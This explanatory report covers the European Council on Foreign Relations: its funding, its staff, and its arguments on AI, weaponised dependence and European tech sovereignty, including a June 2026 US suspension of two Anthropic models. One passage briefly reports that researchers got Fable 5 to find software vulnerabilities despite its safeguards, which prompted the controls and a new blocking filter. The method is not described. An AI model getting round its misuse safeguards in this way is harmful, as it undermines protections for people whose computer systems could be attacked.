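# The European Council on Foreign Relations on AI, great-power rivalry and European tech sovereignty

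## What is the European Council on Foreign Relations, and who pays for its technology work?

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) is a private, non-profit think tank that studies European foreign and security policy and presses governments to conduct more of it together. Mark Leonard, a British political scientist, founded it in 2007 and still directs it. ECFR has more than 90 staff and offices in seven European capitals. Its researchers came to artificial intelligence from foreign policy and write about it mainly as a source of power between states. Their papers repeatedly argue that Europe relies too heavily on American and Chinese technology, and that other governments can use this reliance against it.

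ECFR is separate from the European Union, though it is easily mistaken for part of it because its name resembles that of the European Council, where the presidents and prime ministers of the 27 member states meet to set the Union's direction. ECFR has "no connection to the institutions of the EU", according to its entry in the British charity register, the Charity Commission's *ECFR*. This is true of its governance, but the European Commission is among its donors. ECFR is also separate from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York organisation founded in 1921 that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

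Leonard began with a council of fifty founding members and three chairs: Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, Joschka Fischer, a former German foreign minister, and Mabel van Oranje, a Dutch campaigner. The first funders were George Soros's foundations, the Communitas Foundation, the philanthropist Sigrid Rausing, the bank UniCredit and FRIDE, a Spanish foreign policy institute. At the time, van Oranje worked for one of these funders, the Soros network, as international advocacy director of its Open Society Institute, according to Powerbase's *European Council on Foreign Relations*, an entry in a wiki on lobbying.

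### The Council, the staff and what they publish

The Council has grown from fifty founders to about 350 members. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chairs it with Lykke Friis, who runs the Danish think tank Europa, and Norbert Röttgen, a member of the German parliament. Members are politicians, officials, ambassadors, business leaders, academics and journalists, many of them still in office. ECFR's *German members of the Council* lists a state secretary in the development ministry and the government's coordinator for relations with Poland. Members, whom ECFR calls "goodwill ambassadors" for its ideas, advise the staff through regional and thematic task forces and help with ECFR's work in their own countries.

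The whole Council meets once a year, and the 2026 meeting is in Vienna in June. According to *The European Council on Foreign Relations* (2025), ECFR's brochure for prospective partners, the meeting has kept "the intimacy of a private club". This privacy is a good part of what ECFR offers, because a minister can try out an idea on other ministers without reading about it in the press the next morning. It also makes ECFR's influence hard to trace from outside, since the conversations that might matter most leave no public record.

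The seven European offices are in Berlin, London, Madrid, Paris, Rome, Sofia and Warsaw, with a smaller outpost in Washington. ECFR's research programmes cover Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, the United States, European security and what it calls "European Power", meaning the obstacles to a common EU foreign policy. Most technology work is part of an initiative that cuts across these programmes. In March 2025 the initiative was called Geoeconomics, a term for the use of trade, finance and supply chains for political ends. By early 2026 ECFR had renamed it Geoeconomics and Tech. Its listed subjects include frontier technologies, technological rivalry, trade tensions, non-Western financial systems and the green transition. The initiative covers AI alongside rare earths and sanctions.

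ECFR's main product is the policy brief, a signed research paper that ends in recommendations to governments and EU institutions. Commentaries make one argument and take a few minutes to read. Policy alerts are even shorter and react to the week's events. Leonard hosts a weekly podcast. ECFR also commissions its own opinion polls, on a scale few foreign policy institutes match. For *Home Alone*, a brief on European defence (Zerka and Kobzova, 2026), three polling firms questioned 19,481 people in 15 countries. ECFR has also co-chaired Think7, the group through which think tanks send proposals to the G7 governments.

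Five names come up again and again in the technology work.

- Ulrike Franke, a senior policy fellow in the Paris office, writes on drones, military AI and the future of warfare. She is also an affiliate of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, according to GovAI's *Ulrike Franke*.
- José Ignacio Torreblanca, whom ECFR listed in March 2025 as head of its Madrid office, has written on digital policy and on foreign interference in European democracies.
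- Giorgos Verdi, a policy fellow in the European Power programme, covers AI, chips and cloud computing, and published a commentary on AI and "middle powers" in February 2026.
- Agathe Demarais, a senior policy fellow who led the geoeconomics initiative in 2025, came to the subject from sanctions. Carnegie Endowment's *Agathe Demarais* credits her with *Backfire*, a book on the side effects of American ones. She was still writing for ECFR in early 2026.
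- Tobias Gehrke works on economic coercion, the use of economic threats to change another state's policy. He has discussed Europe's leverage over Donald Trump with Torreblanca on Leonard's podcast, but whether he still holds a post at ECFR is unclear.

Under the *Imprint*, the legal notice on ECFR's website, publications represent their authors' views and not a collective position of ECFR or its Council members. A headline such as "ECFR calls for a European cloud" is therefore wrong, because only one or two people called for it and the 350 Council members may not agree. Still, ECFR chooses whom to hire and what to commission, and its technology writers disagree more about how to address Europe's technological dependence than about whether it is a problem.

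### Who pays

The latest official accounts cover ECFR's British charity, which took in £7.37 million in 2024 and spent £7.67 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history ECFR*. Its income was £4.56 million in 2021, so it grew by more than half in three years. But ECFR's *General privacy notice* lists the charity as one of six legal entities in five countries, under an umbrella association in Berlin. The charity's figures may therefore leave out part of the group's money, and they certainly leave out most of its staff, since Open Charities' *ECFR*, a copy of the register data, gives the charity 18 employees. The figures also don't identify donors, and about 98% of the 2024 income falls under the single heading "charitable activities".

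Information about who funds ECFR has to come from ECFR itself. Its March 2025 brochure divides its funding into shares of 68.62%, 23.76% and 7.62%, which most likely come from foundations, governments and corporations respectively. The largest single donor used to be Soros's Open Society Foundations, which gave about £2.35 million in 2017, roughly a third of that year's income. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator gave about £0.71 million that year. ECFR's current donor list, *Our funding*, still includes both but gives no amounts, so it doesn't show what share Open Society now provides.

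In March 2025 ECFR listed Amazon, Apple and Google among its corporate donors, and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, among its non-profit donors. None of the four is on the current list, which still includes Nokia and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, along with banks, insurers and energy firms. The foundations listed now include Luminate, which was set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and funds work on the power of technology companies.

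Luminate Projects Limited funded ECFR's most prominent technology paper, *Get over your X*, according to the paper's acknowledgments. The brief, which Verdi published in late 2025, argues that the EU should build a "EuroStack", meaning European alternatives at the main layers of digital technology, from chips to AI.

The acknowledgment shows that Luminate paid, but not whether it suggested the topic, saw a draft, or found an author who already held the views it hoped to see published. Money usually influences think tanks in the last way, which is hard to detect because no one has to change a sentence. A funder worried about Silicon Valley pays for a paper on escaping it, while a paper on the benefits of American cloud services goes unwritten because it has no sponsor. We can learn more from this kind of funding about which questions get asked than about whether the answers are right, so Verdi's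 figures and recommendations have to be judged on their evidence.

The donor lists allow a rough check on donor influence. Verdi wants the EU to put the dominant cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, under stricter competition rules and to reserve sensitive public contracts for European providers. ECFR published this within a year of naming both companies as donors. Either they had no veto or they had already stopped donating, but the list is undated, so it is unclear which. Nokia, also a donor, seems to have the opposite interest, since it could gain from a policy of buying European. Yet Verdi cites Nokia as evidence that Europe is already strong in network equipment, and argues that the EU should therefore spend its money on other layers of the EuroStack first. That does not look like a favour to Nokia, though one paper and one donor are weak evidence.

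Governments may be the more awkward donors, though they attract less comment. The current list has 29 public bodies, including the European Commission and the foreign ministries of a dozen countries. Seven are French, including the prime minister's office and the ministries for the economy and the armed forces, and French governments have long wanted Europe to prefer European suppliers. An earlier version of ECFR's *Our funding* also listed the European Parliament and the EU's diplomatic service. ECFR therefore advises institutions that help fund its advice. This probably affects what a brief recommends less than how bluntly its author can say that a particular ministry has failed.

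ECFR says it seeks funding from diverse sources so that no donor matters enough to dictate to it, and it calls this diversity "critical" to its independence. It also commits itself to "integrity, independence, objectivity, and accountability" in accepting any funds, and in an older fundraising code it promised to deal with donors openly. These principles are sensible, but outsiders could test them much better if the donor list included amounts.

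ECFR is also listed in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that seek to influence EU policy declare what they spend on it. LobbyFacts' *European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR)*, which republishes register data, lists declared lobbying costs of €100,000 to €199,999 for 2019, a quarter of one full-time post, and 14 meetings with the Commission. LobbyFacts warns that the costs look high and that ECFR may have over-declared them. The figures are old and cover only lobbying in Brussels, while much of ECFR's persuasion happens in national capitals.

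### Who decides technology policy in the EU

ECFR keeps offices in the capitals because power over technology is divided between EU institutions and national governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws and enforces many of them. In 2025 it fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under the EU's digital rules. To become law, a proposal normally needs the agreement of both the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states sit. The European Council, where presidents and prime ministers meet, is a separate body that sets priorities but does not pass laws. National governments remain responsible for national security and license exports of sensitive technology. They also control most of the money. Verdi notes that the European Chips Act, the EU's plan to make more semiconductors at home, drew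 its funding mainly from national subsidies. National and local authorities also do most public purchasing, which Verdi puts at around 15% of the EU's annual GDP. If the Commission wrote a rule favouring European cloud providers, it would still depend largely on the Spanish and Polish governments whether the Spanish health service or the Polish army bought from one.

### Weaponised dependence and tech sovereignty

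Two terms are central to the argument in ECFR's technology papers. The first, *weaponised dependence*, is a state's use of another's reliance on its technology, trade or finance to force concessions. The idea comes from the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. They pointed out that global networks, which were supposed to make countries too interdependent to hurt one another, are lopsided. Payments, data and components flow through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through, which they called the panopticon effect, or shut others out, the chokepoint effect. Their early examples were the SWIFT system for messages between banks and the infrastructure of the internet.

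Verdi describes the same two mechanisms, watching and shutting out, in Europe's position. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 allows a form of watching, because US authorities can request data from cloud companies even when the servers are abroad. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court was shut out of American digital services after the US imposed sanctions on him. American officials also threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network unless Kyiv agreed to a deal on minerals, which meets the strict definition because the threat came with a demand.

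Some restrictions are not meant to extract a concession. In his last weeks in office, President Joe Biden adopted a rule that capped how many advanced AI chips a number of countries, including some EU members, could import. Verdi describes it as a measure to stop chips leaking to China, with no concession on offer that would have lifted the cap. The rule was an export control, a government rule on which foreigners may receive a technology, and it affected Europeans without targeting them. The difference between an export control and blackmail matters little to a company waiting for chips, but it matters a good deal to a government, which can bargain only if the other side wants something from it.

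The proposed remedy is *tech sovereignty*, also called "digital sovereignty", which means Europe's ability to use and control the technologies it needs without another state being able to cut it off or dictate terms. It doesn't require self-sufficiency or European ownership of everything. Amazon has announced a "European Sovereign Cloud" under local control, run by EU citizens and governed by EU law. Verdi doubts that such arrangements are enough for tech sovereignty, because Washington could extend its restrictions to the subsidiary or go after the parent company in the United States.

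## How does ECFR say AI shifts power between states, and have events borne it out?

*Geo-tech politics*, a July 2021 ECFR paper by Ulrike Franke and José Ignacio Torreblanca, set out the basic argument of ECFR's technology work. They argue that new technologies have always moved power from some states to others, because they make economies richer and armies stronger, and because whoever manufactures a product decides which values and standards go into it. They think AI might change warfare as gunpowder and the tank did, and other governments already treat it as a contest. A US commission on AI and national security mentioned China 699 times in its report and Europe 93 times.

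Franke and Torreblanca argue that the EU sees technology mainly as a matter of economics. By then, 21 member states had published AI policy documents. Economics or innovation ministries had led the work on almost all of them, and very few governments besides the French asked how AI would affect the balance of power. Franke and Torreblanca trace this view of technology to the EU's origins as a market whose members kept control of their own defence. The documents are good evidence of what ministries were thinking about, but weaker evidence that Europe lost power as a result.

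They say this neglect leaves Europe vulnerable in two ways. First, Europe depends on states that lead in a technology and can withhold it or attach conditions. Their examples are 5G mobile networks, the undersea cables that carry 97% of internet traffic, and technical standards, which are costly to change once someone else has set them. Second, Europe is exposed to foreign interference through disinformation on social networks and AI-made deepfakes, which had already fooled some European politicians.

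Franke and Torreblanca found that people at the 2020 Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of leaders and ministers, regarded the EU as at best a mediator between the United States and China. They consider this a weak position, because a mediator that buys its technology from both sides has little to withhold from either, while each side can press it to join a bloc and can write the standards it will have to follow. The EU had counted on the size of its market to spread its rules abroad, as happened with its data protection law, the GDPR. Franke and Torreblanca doubt that this will work so easily again, because other governments now see technology rules as a question of power.

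ECFR's 5G example complicates its argument. Europe had two of the world's leading suppliers and the United States had no comparable one, yet Washington treated the choice of supplier as a test of the alliance. Owning the technology didn't protect Europe from US pressure, probably because Europe also relied on the United States for its defence.

### From Chinese networks to American services

In 2021 Franke and Torreblanca worried mainly about China. They warned against dependence on foreign providers, "particularly non-democratic states", and wanted a transatlantic data agreement that would help the EU and the US take on China together. By late 2025, when Giorgos Verdi wrote ECFR's *Get over your X*, he thought Europe had discussed its dependence on China at length but had barely examined its dependence on America. Three American companies supplied 70% of Europe's cloud infrastructure. Mistral,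 the French company he called Europe's last hope in AI models, had 2% of the world market for large language models.

Franke and Torreblanca worried about interference by authoritarian governments, but a more recent ECFR commentary, *Musk's war on European democracy*, proposes remedies for political interference through X, an American platform.

Verdi's case against Washington relies on the three episodes mentioned earlier, and they are less alike than they first appear.

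Biden's cap on chip exports, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, affected EU members most directly. It exempted 18 close allies, ten of them in the EU: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 member states, among them Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic countries, faced a cap. Verdi writes that the rule affected 18 states, but he seems to have confused this with the number of exempt allies. He also writes that the administration had no interest in a deal, but according to the White House fact sheet, a country could double its cap, to about 100,000 advanced chips, if its government aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's. The rule was therefore a little closer to leverage than Verdi allows. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

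Washington did not carry out its threat to cut off Ukraine's Starlink service, but the threat was credible because there was no substitute. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the network, had said Ukraine's "entire frontline" would collapse without it. When the Polish foreign minister suggested his country might look for another supplier, Musk told him to be quiet.

At the International Criminal Court, individuals did lose access to services. The chief prosecutor was one, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, was another, according to *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government. At the end of 2025, there was good evidence that Washington could cut people off and was willing to threaten it, but no cut-off had yet affected Europe as a whole.

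China's leverage comes from its dominance of the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. Beijing had recently extended its export restrictions to some that chipmakers need. One ECFR paper describes this near-monopoly as leverage that Beijing wields deliberately, and calls for "a deterrence strategy with teeth". Another ECFR author argues that Beijing no longer needs to use economic coercion actively to shape Europe's economic agenda. That claim is plausible but very hard to test, because if governments give way before anyone threatens them, the most successful coercion leaves no incident to point to. Chinese leverage also acts more slowly than American leverage, because a factory can run on its stock of magnets for a while, whereas a company that rents an AI model has nothing in reserve.

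### "Liberation Day 2.0" and the order of 12 June 2026

Verdi opened his brief with a scenario named after Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025. In the scenario, Trump signs an executive order in November 2026 that lets him restrict foreigners' access to American digital services. Early in 2027, the State Department sanctions Romanian prosecutors for charging a former presidential candidate, and American companies close the prosecutors' accounts. The Commerce Department then requires a licence for each export of advanced AI chips for data centres, and offers the EU an exemption if it drops its digital rules.

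By early December 2026 there was no report of an order like this, but on 12 June the US government had done something that looked similar. Three days earlier, the American AI company Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the 12 June order required the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

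A report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, prompted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one attack in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June.

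| | Verdi's scenario | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | European digital rules and taxes | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Stated motive | National security and technological supremacy | National security |
| Legal tool | A new executive order with emergency powers | An export control letter from the Commerce Department |
| Services affected | Cloud services, AI applications, military software | Two AI models; Anthropic's others stayed available |
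| People affected | Foreign users | Foreign nationals on paper, all users in practice |
| Demand on Europe | Drop the digital rules, in return for chips | None known |
| Duration | Open-ended | 18 days |

The coercion scenario that opens Verdi's brief fits the event poorly on motive and scale. A more useful warning a few paragraphs later fits it much better. He warned that coercion was only one danger, and that Europe might face shutdowns "for any number of reasons", as the Biden rule had shown. He also doubted that American technology companies could hold out against a determined administration, and Anthropic complied the same day with an order it considered unjustified.

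### The dispute over the "kill switch"

Europeans had for some time called Washington's power to turn off American technology abroad a "kill switch". Within days of the order, politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders were calling for European AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

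The French AI and Digital Council made the case most fully in its note of 15 June, which called the order unprecedented and the kill switch made real. It still thought a large or lasting shutdown of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, was unlikely. The Council thought Washington had deliberately targeted non-Americans to extend its containment of China from chips to models, partly to stop Chinese laboratories from training cheaper models on the answers of American ones, a technique known as distillation. The note was written three days after the order, and what has emerged since offers little support for its account of the motive. It also described the suspension as one for "non-US users", although Americans had lost access too.

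Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Anthropic episode*. He noted press reports that the administration had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users. When that failed, it needed a legal tool that worked at once, and American law gives it no general power to recall an AI model. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act is designed to direct production and would be an odd way to stop a product. Export controls were available immediately, but they apply only to foreigners. Christakis argues that the order singled out foreign nationals because the statute does. He still thinks nationality is a poor test of who is dangerous, since the order restricts French hospital defenders but not American criminals.

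Christakis is more convincing on motive. A government that wanted to hurt Europe would probably not start by taking the product away from its own citizens. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote at the time that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on general release. Nobody has identified a demand that Washington made of any European government. Without one, the order belongs in the same category as the Biden rule and doesn't count as weaponised dependence.

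Still, the order affected Americans and Europeans equally only for the first two weeks. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while foreign partners waited. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been in talks about access just before the order and got the model only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Britain had asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports. That refusal is weaker evidence of discrimination than the sequence in which access returned, because an exception would have given the British something Americans didn't have either. The staggered return shows that nationality mattered once the government began to ration the model.

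Events after the order support ECFR's general argument better than the order itself does. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, considers those fears overblown, since the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. But Reiners also reports that the Commission's most senior digital official went to Washington to sign, asked above all for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and got nothing. The EU's bargaining position was much as Franke and Torreblanca had described it five years earlier. Europe's most tempting alternative, Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, also fits their account. These models are cheap, and their developers release the weights, the files that make up the model, so no government can switch off a downloaded copy.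 But if Europe turns to them out of fear of Washington, it may end up more reliant on Beijing.

The next restriction may be subtler. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) foresees "capability tiering", in which different countries receive different versions of the same American system. Verdi had also suggested that Washington could downgrade AI models for allies, pointing to Trump's announcement that any F-47 fighter jets sold to them would be downgraded. A weaker model would be harder to protest against than a shutdown, because the customer might not know what was missing.

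### ECFR's response and its forecasts

ECFR appears to have been slow to comment on the cut-off, even though its own author had imagined a similar event. On 27 June, two weeks after the order, its list of geoeconomics publications had nothing on the subject. That list covers only one programme, and staff may have commented elsewhere. Verdi's departure may partly explain the delay. A podcast page, ELIAMEP's *Artificial Intelligence as a Growth Engine* (2026), shows that by the end of April he was working for the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies.

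ECFR also publishes ten predictions every year and grades the previous year's. ECFR's *2026* reports a score of 7 out of 10 for the 2025 predictions, graded by an ECFR colleague. Two of the predictions for 2026 concern technology.

One prediction is that Europe's "techlash" would turn openly protectionist, with large fines and market restrictions for American companies and rules that effectively block Chinese electric cars and renewable technology. Europe does seem to be moving in that direction. The Commission announced measures in June to strengthen European chips and cloud computing, and Reiners describes a series of new laws to protect European markets from China. But in October French and German leaders were still pushing for a tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods, which suggests that the existing rules did not yet do so. Half a point seems fair for the Chinese part.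 The American part can't be scored until the Commission's record of fines and restrictions for the year is complete.

The other prediction is that AI would strengthen the state more than it disrupted society, as governments used it for tax collection, surveillance and military logistics. This is hard to grade because the authors gave no measure of state capacity and no threshold for disruption. The June order did show a state's power growing with AI, but Washington gained leverage by controlling who could use a model, whereas the prediction was about governments using AI themselves. The authors did expect links between countries to be "weaponised" in 2026, but they didn't mention a cut-off of AI services. Only weeks earlier, Verdi had published a fictional scenario with such a cut-off, set in the same year and within five months of the actual event. "Europe 2031", another fictional scenario,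 had put the cut-off in 2029, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*.

### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

ECFR's writers focus on who controls AI and pay much less attention to whether anyone can control it. Franke and Torreblanca worry about biased systems that leave people no appeal, governments that use AI to control their populations, disinformation, autonomous weapons and the erosion of nuclear deterrence. Nearly all of these are things a state does to its citizens or rivals. They barely mention criminals who use AI to attack a hospital, or systems that act against their developers' intentions. Verdi's brief considers only the dangers that someone will withhold the technology, degrade it or use it to spy.

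Other Europeans have addressed both subjects. In *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, Schnitzer, Privitera, Aghion and colleagues (2026) are as worried as Verdi that wealth and leverage from AI will concentrate outside Europe, but they begin with AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems.

Because of this omission, ECFR's framework helps readers judge who gained power from the June order, but not whether the misuse Washington said it was acting against was a real danger. Christakis points out that restricting a powerful model because its safeguards may have failed is close to what Europe has long advocated, and that European authorities with the same warning would have come under pressure to act.

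It also matters for ECFR's recommendations. Verdi wants Europe to lead in open-source AI, partly because anyone can adapt such models to their own needs. Another advantage is that foreign governments can't recall them. But European governments can't either, and Verdi doesn't discuss what should happen if a freely available model becomes as good at breaking into computers as Mythos 5.

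## What does ECFR want Europe to do about its dependence, and would it work?

ECFR's recommendations have become narrower and more concrete since 2024. The broadest are in *Control-Alt-Deliver*, a 2024 brief by José Ignacio Torreblanca and Giorgos Verdi. It proposed a "digital grand strategy" for the incoming European Commission, in which the EU would pursue innovation, economic security and international influence together because each affects the others. Cheap imported technology speeds up innovation but deepens dependence. Protecting European industry reduces dependence but can slow innovation and annoy partners. If Europe makes little technology of its own, it will struggle to persuade other countries to adopt its rules.

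European savers send about €300 billion a year to the United States, and nearly 30% of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved abroad. To support innovation, Torreblanca and Verdi mainly propose more funding. They would let pension funds and insurers invest more in young companies, and would fund institutes like Germany's Fraunhofer network, which help ordinary firms use new technology. For economic security, they propose a law to attract investment in critical technologies, and "Tech Clubs" of countries that coordinate export controls and promise one another supplies. To increase Europe's influence, they want an EU digital ambassador, with attachés around the world.

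The brief explains the tensions between the goals well but gives less help with choosing between them. Torreblanca and Verdi insist that "positive-sum" policies can reconcile the goals, so they offer little guidance on what to drop to a government that can't afford them all. Later ECFR papers prioritise some goals over others.

### Bargaining with ASML

ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, a 2025 commentary, accepts that Europe will not lead in AI for the foreseeable future. It recommends *strategic indispensability*, which means controlling a part of a supply chain that others cannot replace, so that Europe can use access to it in bargaining.

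The best example is ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. It has 79% of the world lithography market and is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines required for the most advanced chips. ECFR's April 2025 policy alert, *Back to the future*, has the most precise proposal for using this position. Europe would keep restricting lithography exports to China, and in return the United States would guarantee Europe an uninterrupted supply of AI chips.

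The starting point is sound, because Washington wants to keep the machines out of China and the Dutch government issues the licences. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel make a similar case in *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026), noting that American controls on lithography work only with Dutch cooperation. But for a swap to work, Washington would have to believe that the Netherlands would let China buy more machines if the chips stopped coming.

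ASML might welcome that, since China accounted for 33% of its sales in 2025, but the Dutch government probably would not dare. Verdi himself considers European retaliation against Washington improbable, because Europe depends on American military protection. According to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026), the Netherlands has restricted ASML only under American pressure. It withdrew the licence for EUV exports to China in 2019, after the Dutch prime minister visited the White House, and restricted more equipment in 2023.

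Europe does not control the machines alone, either. ASML gets its optics from Zeiss in Germany, but it builds the light source in San Diego. Under the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States can control goods made abroad if they rely on American technology, so it could try to block sales that the Dutch government had approved. National governments decide on export licences, so the Commission could not offer the swap without Dutch consent. The ECFR commentary acknowledges that the Dutch would bear most of the burden of a bargain that benefited 27 countries.

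A bill before the US Congress would remove much of Europe's remaining bargaining power. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban exports to China of deep ultraviolet machines, an older generation of lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. Casteels explains that if they refused, the bill would direct Washington to extend its own rule to any machine with a single American component. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, as AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records.

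In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress in protest, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch are defending ASML's freedom to sell to China, but under the swap they would promise to keep limiting it.

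The 150 days do suggest that Washington would rather have Dutch consent than act without it. The Netherlands can make American controls slower and more expensive to enforce, which gives it some leverage, though probably not enough to secure a guaranteed supply of chips. Europe also already provides related cooperation without getting anything in return. It imports $40 billion of American AI chips and keeps them out of "destinations of concern", including China, according to IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026).

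The ECFR commentary also suggests trading exports of lithography machines for access to compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Withholding the machines from the factories that supply America would be a stronger threat, but this would also hurt Europe. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, gets more than 99% of its revenue from outside Europe, and those factories make the chips Europe wants to buy.

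The other two things ECFR thinks could make Europe indispensable are industrial data and manufacturing. To use either, foreign AI companies might have to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice or share production of automated systems. Europe's factories could matter a great deal if AI designs drugs and vehicles that someone then has to make. But the factories belong to thousands of private firms, and governments can't easily order them to turn customers away. The commentary also cites Europe's surplus in goods trade with the United States as a strength, but it's at least as much a weakness, because it gives Washington something to put tariffs on.

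Poitiers and Schenk argue more modestly that countries that need European inputs gain an interest in keeping Europe supplied and stable, even if nobody makes a threat. I find this version easier to defend.

### "Just enough" technology

ECFR's *Get over your X* shifts the focus from bargaining to building European technology. According to Verdi, the EuroStack idea had circulated among civil society groups and antitrust specialists for about two years before Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman took it up in 2025 as a defence against pressure from Washington and Beijing. The EuroStack's layers depend on one another because AI needs cloud computing, and cloud computing needs chips.

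Verdi agrees with critics that owning every layer would cost far too much. He wants "just enough" capability, and limits the plan with three principles. European products should compete alongside American ones without replacing them. Critical state functions, such as defence and public administration, should switch to European technology first, while farming, education and tourism can keep using American technology. The EU should start with the layers where the risk of weaponisation is greatest.

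The second principle leaves out a large middle ground of banks, hospitals and power grids, where a shutdown could do as much harm as one in a ministry. Verdi himself departs from the principle when he cites Estonia and Greece hiring OpenAI for their school systems as a sign of European weakness, since he lists education as a lower-risk sector.

His plan for the four priority layers, with periods counted from late 2025, is as follows.

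| Layer | Gap | Target | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Under €12bn of public investment in 2023, against $66bn in the US | €60bn of public funding in 2–5 years; reusable rockets in 5–10 | Defence budgets, a space fund, faster procurement |
| Chips | 1% of world chip design, under 10% of manufacturing | More mainstream chips; a real design industry in 5–10 years | A second Chips Act, private investment, a design academy |
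| Cloud | European share down from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2025; three US firms hold 70% | European operators for sensitive uses; no market-share goal | Competition rules, "Buy European" quotas |
| AI | Planned sites worth 2% of world compute by 2027; Mistral has 2% of the model market | 5% of world compute in 2–5 years, 10% in 5–10 | Open-source funding, venture capital, EU-wide company rules |

The target means roughly a fivefold rise in space spending. Verdi suggests counting this money towards NATO's defence goal, where it would compete with ammunition and air defence for funds. The EU's planned IRIS² network will have 290 satellites and won't operate before 2031, while Starlink already had about 8,000 when he wrote. He would also abolish the European Space Agency's rule that each country gets contracts in proportion to its contribution. That would make procurement more efficient, but the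 rule is probably one reason countries contribute.

The chips plan would reduce Europe's dependence on China, but not its dependence on the United States for AI chips. Verdi wants Europe to make more of the mainstream chips used in cars and industrial machines, which would do nothing about Nvidia's near-monopoly on AI chips. ECFR's advice shifted within the year, since the April 2025 policy alert had called for subsidies to make AI chips in Europe. The later advice is more realistic, because Intel cancelled its advanced factory in Magdeburg in July 2025 for lack of customers.

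Even factories for mainstream chips may protect Europe less than Verdi hopes. Bruegel describes how the Dutch government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Nexperia made wafers in Hamburg but sent them to Dongguan in China for cutting and packaging. Beijing blocked the finished chips from returning, European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch suspended their intervention. The lesson for a second Chips Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, is that Europe needs to cut and package chips as well as make wafers.

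On cloud computing, Verdi cites the Dutch technology expert Bert Hubert, who compares the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to IKEA because customers find everything in one place and don't want a rival that offers less. Verdi would therefore stop the hyperscalers from tying services together and charging customers to move their data out, and would use public contracts to give European firms a guaranteed market. Officials told him they feared such contracts would break world trade rules, but he points to an exception for purchases indispensable to national security. That exception is easier to apply to cloud services for an army than to those for a town library.

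The cost of the transition is disputed. *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions* (Hale, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a technology lobby group challenged the Commission's figures and warned that abandoning American clouds could cost billions. The group has an obvious interest in a high number, but Verdi puts no price on the cloud part of his plan, so it is hard to say whether "just enough" is affordable.

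### What 5% of world compute would take

Verdi's compute target is more demanding than it sounds because compute is also growing elsewhere. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, the total in 2030 would be eight times its 2027 level, and Europe would need an eightfold increase just to stay at 2%. Reaching 5% would take two and a half times that, a twentyfold increase in three years. Going from 5% to 10% by 2035 would take a further 64-fold increase.

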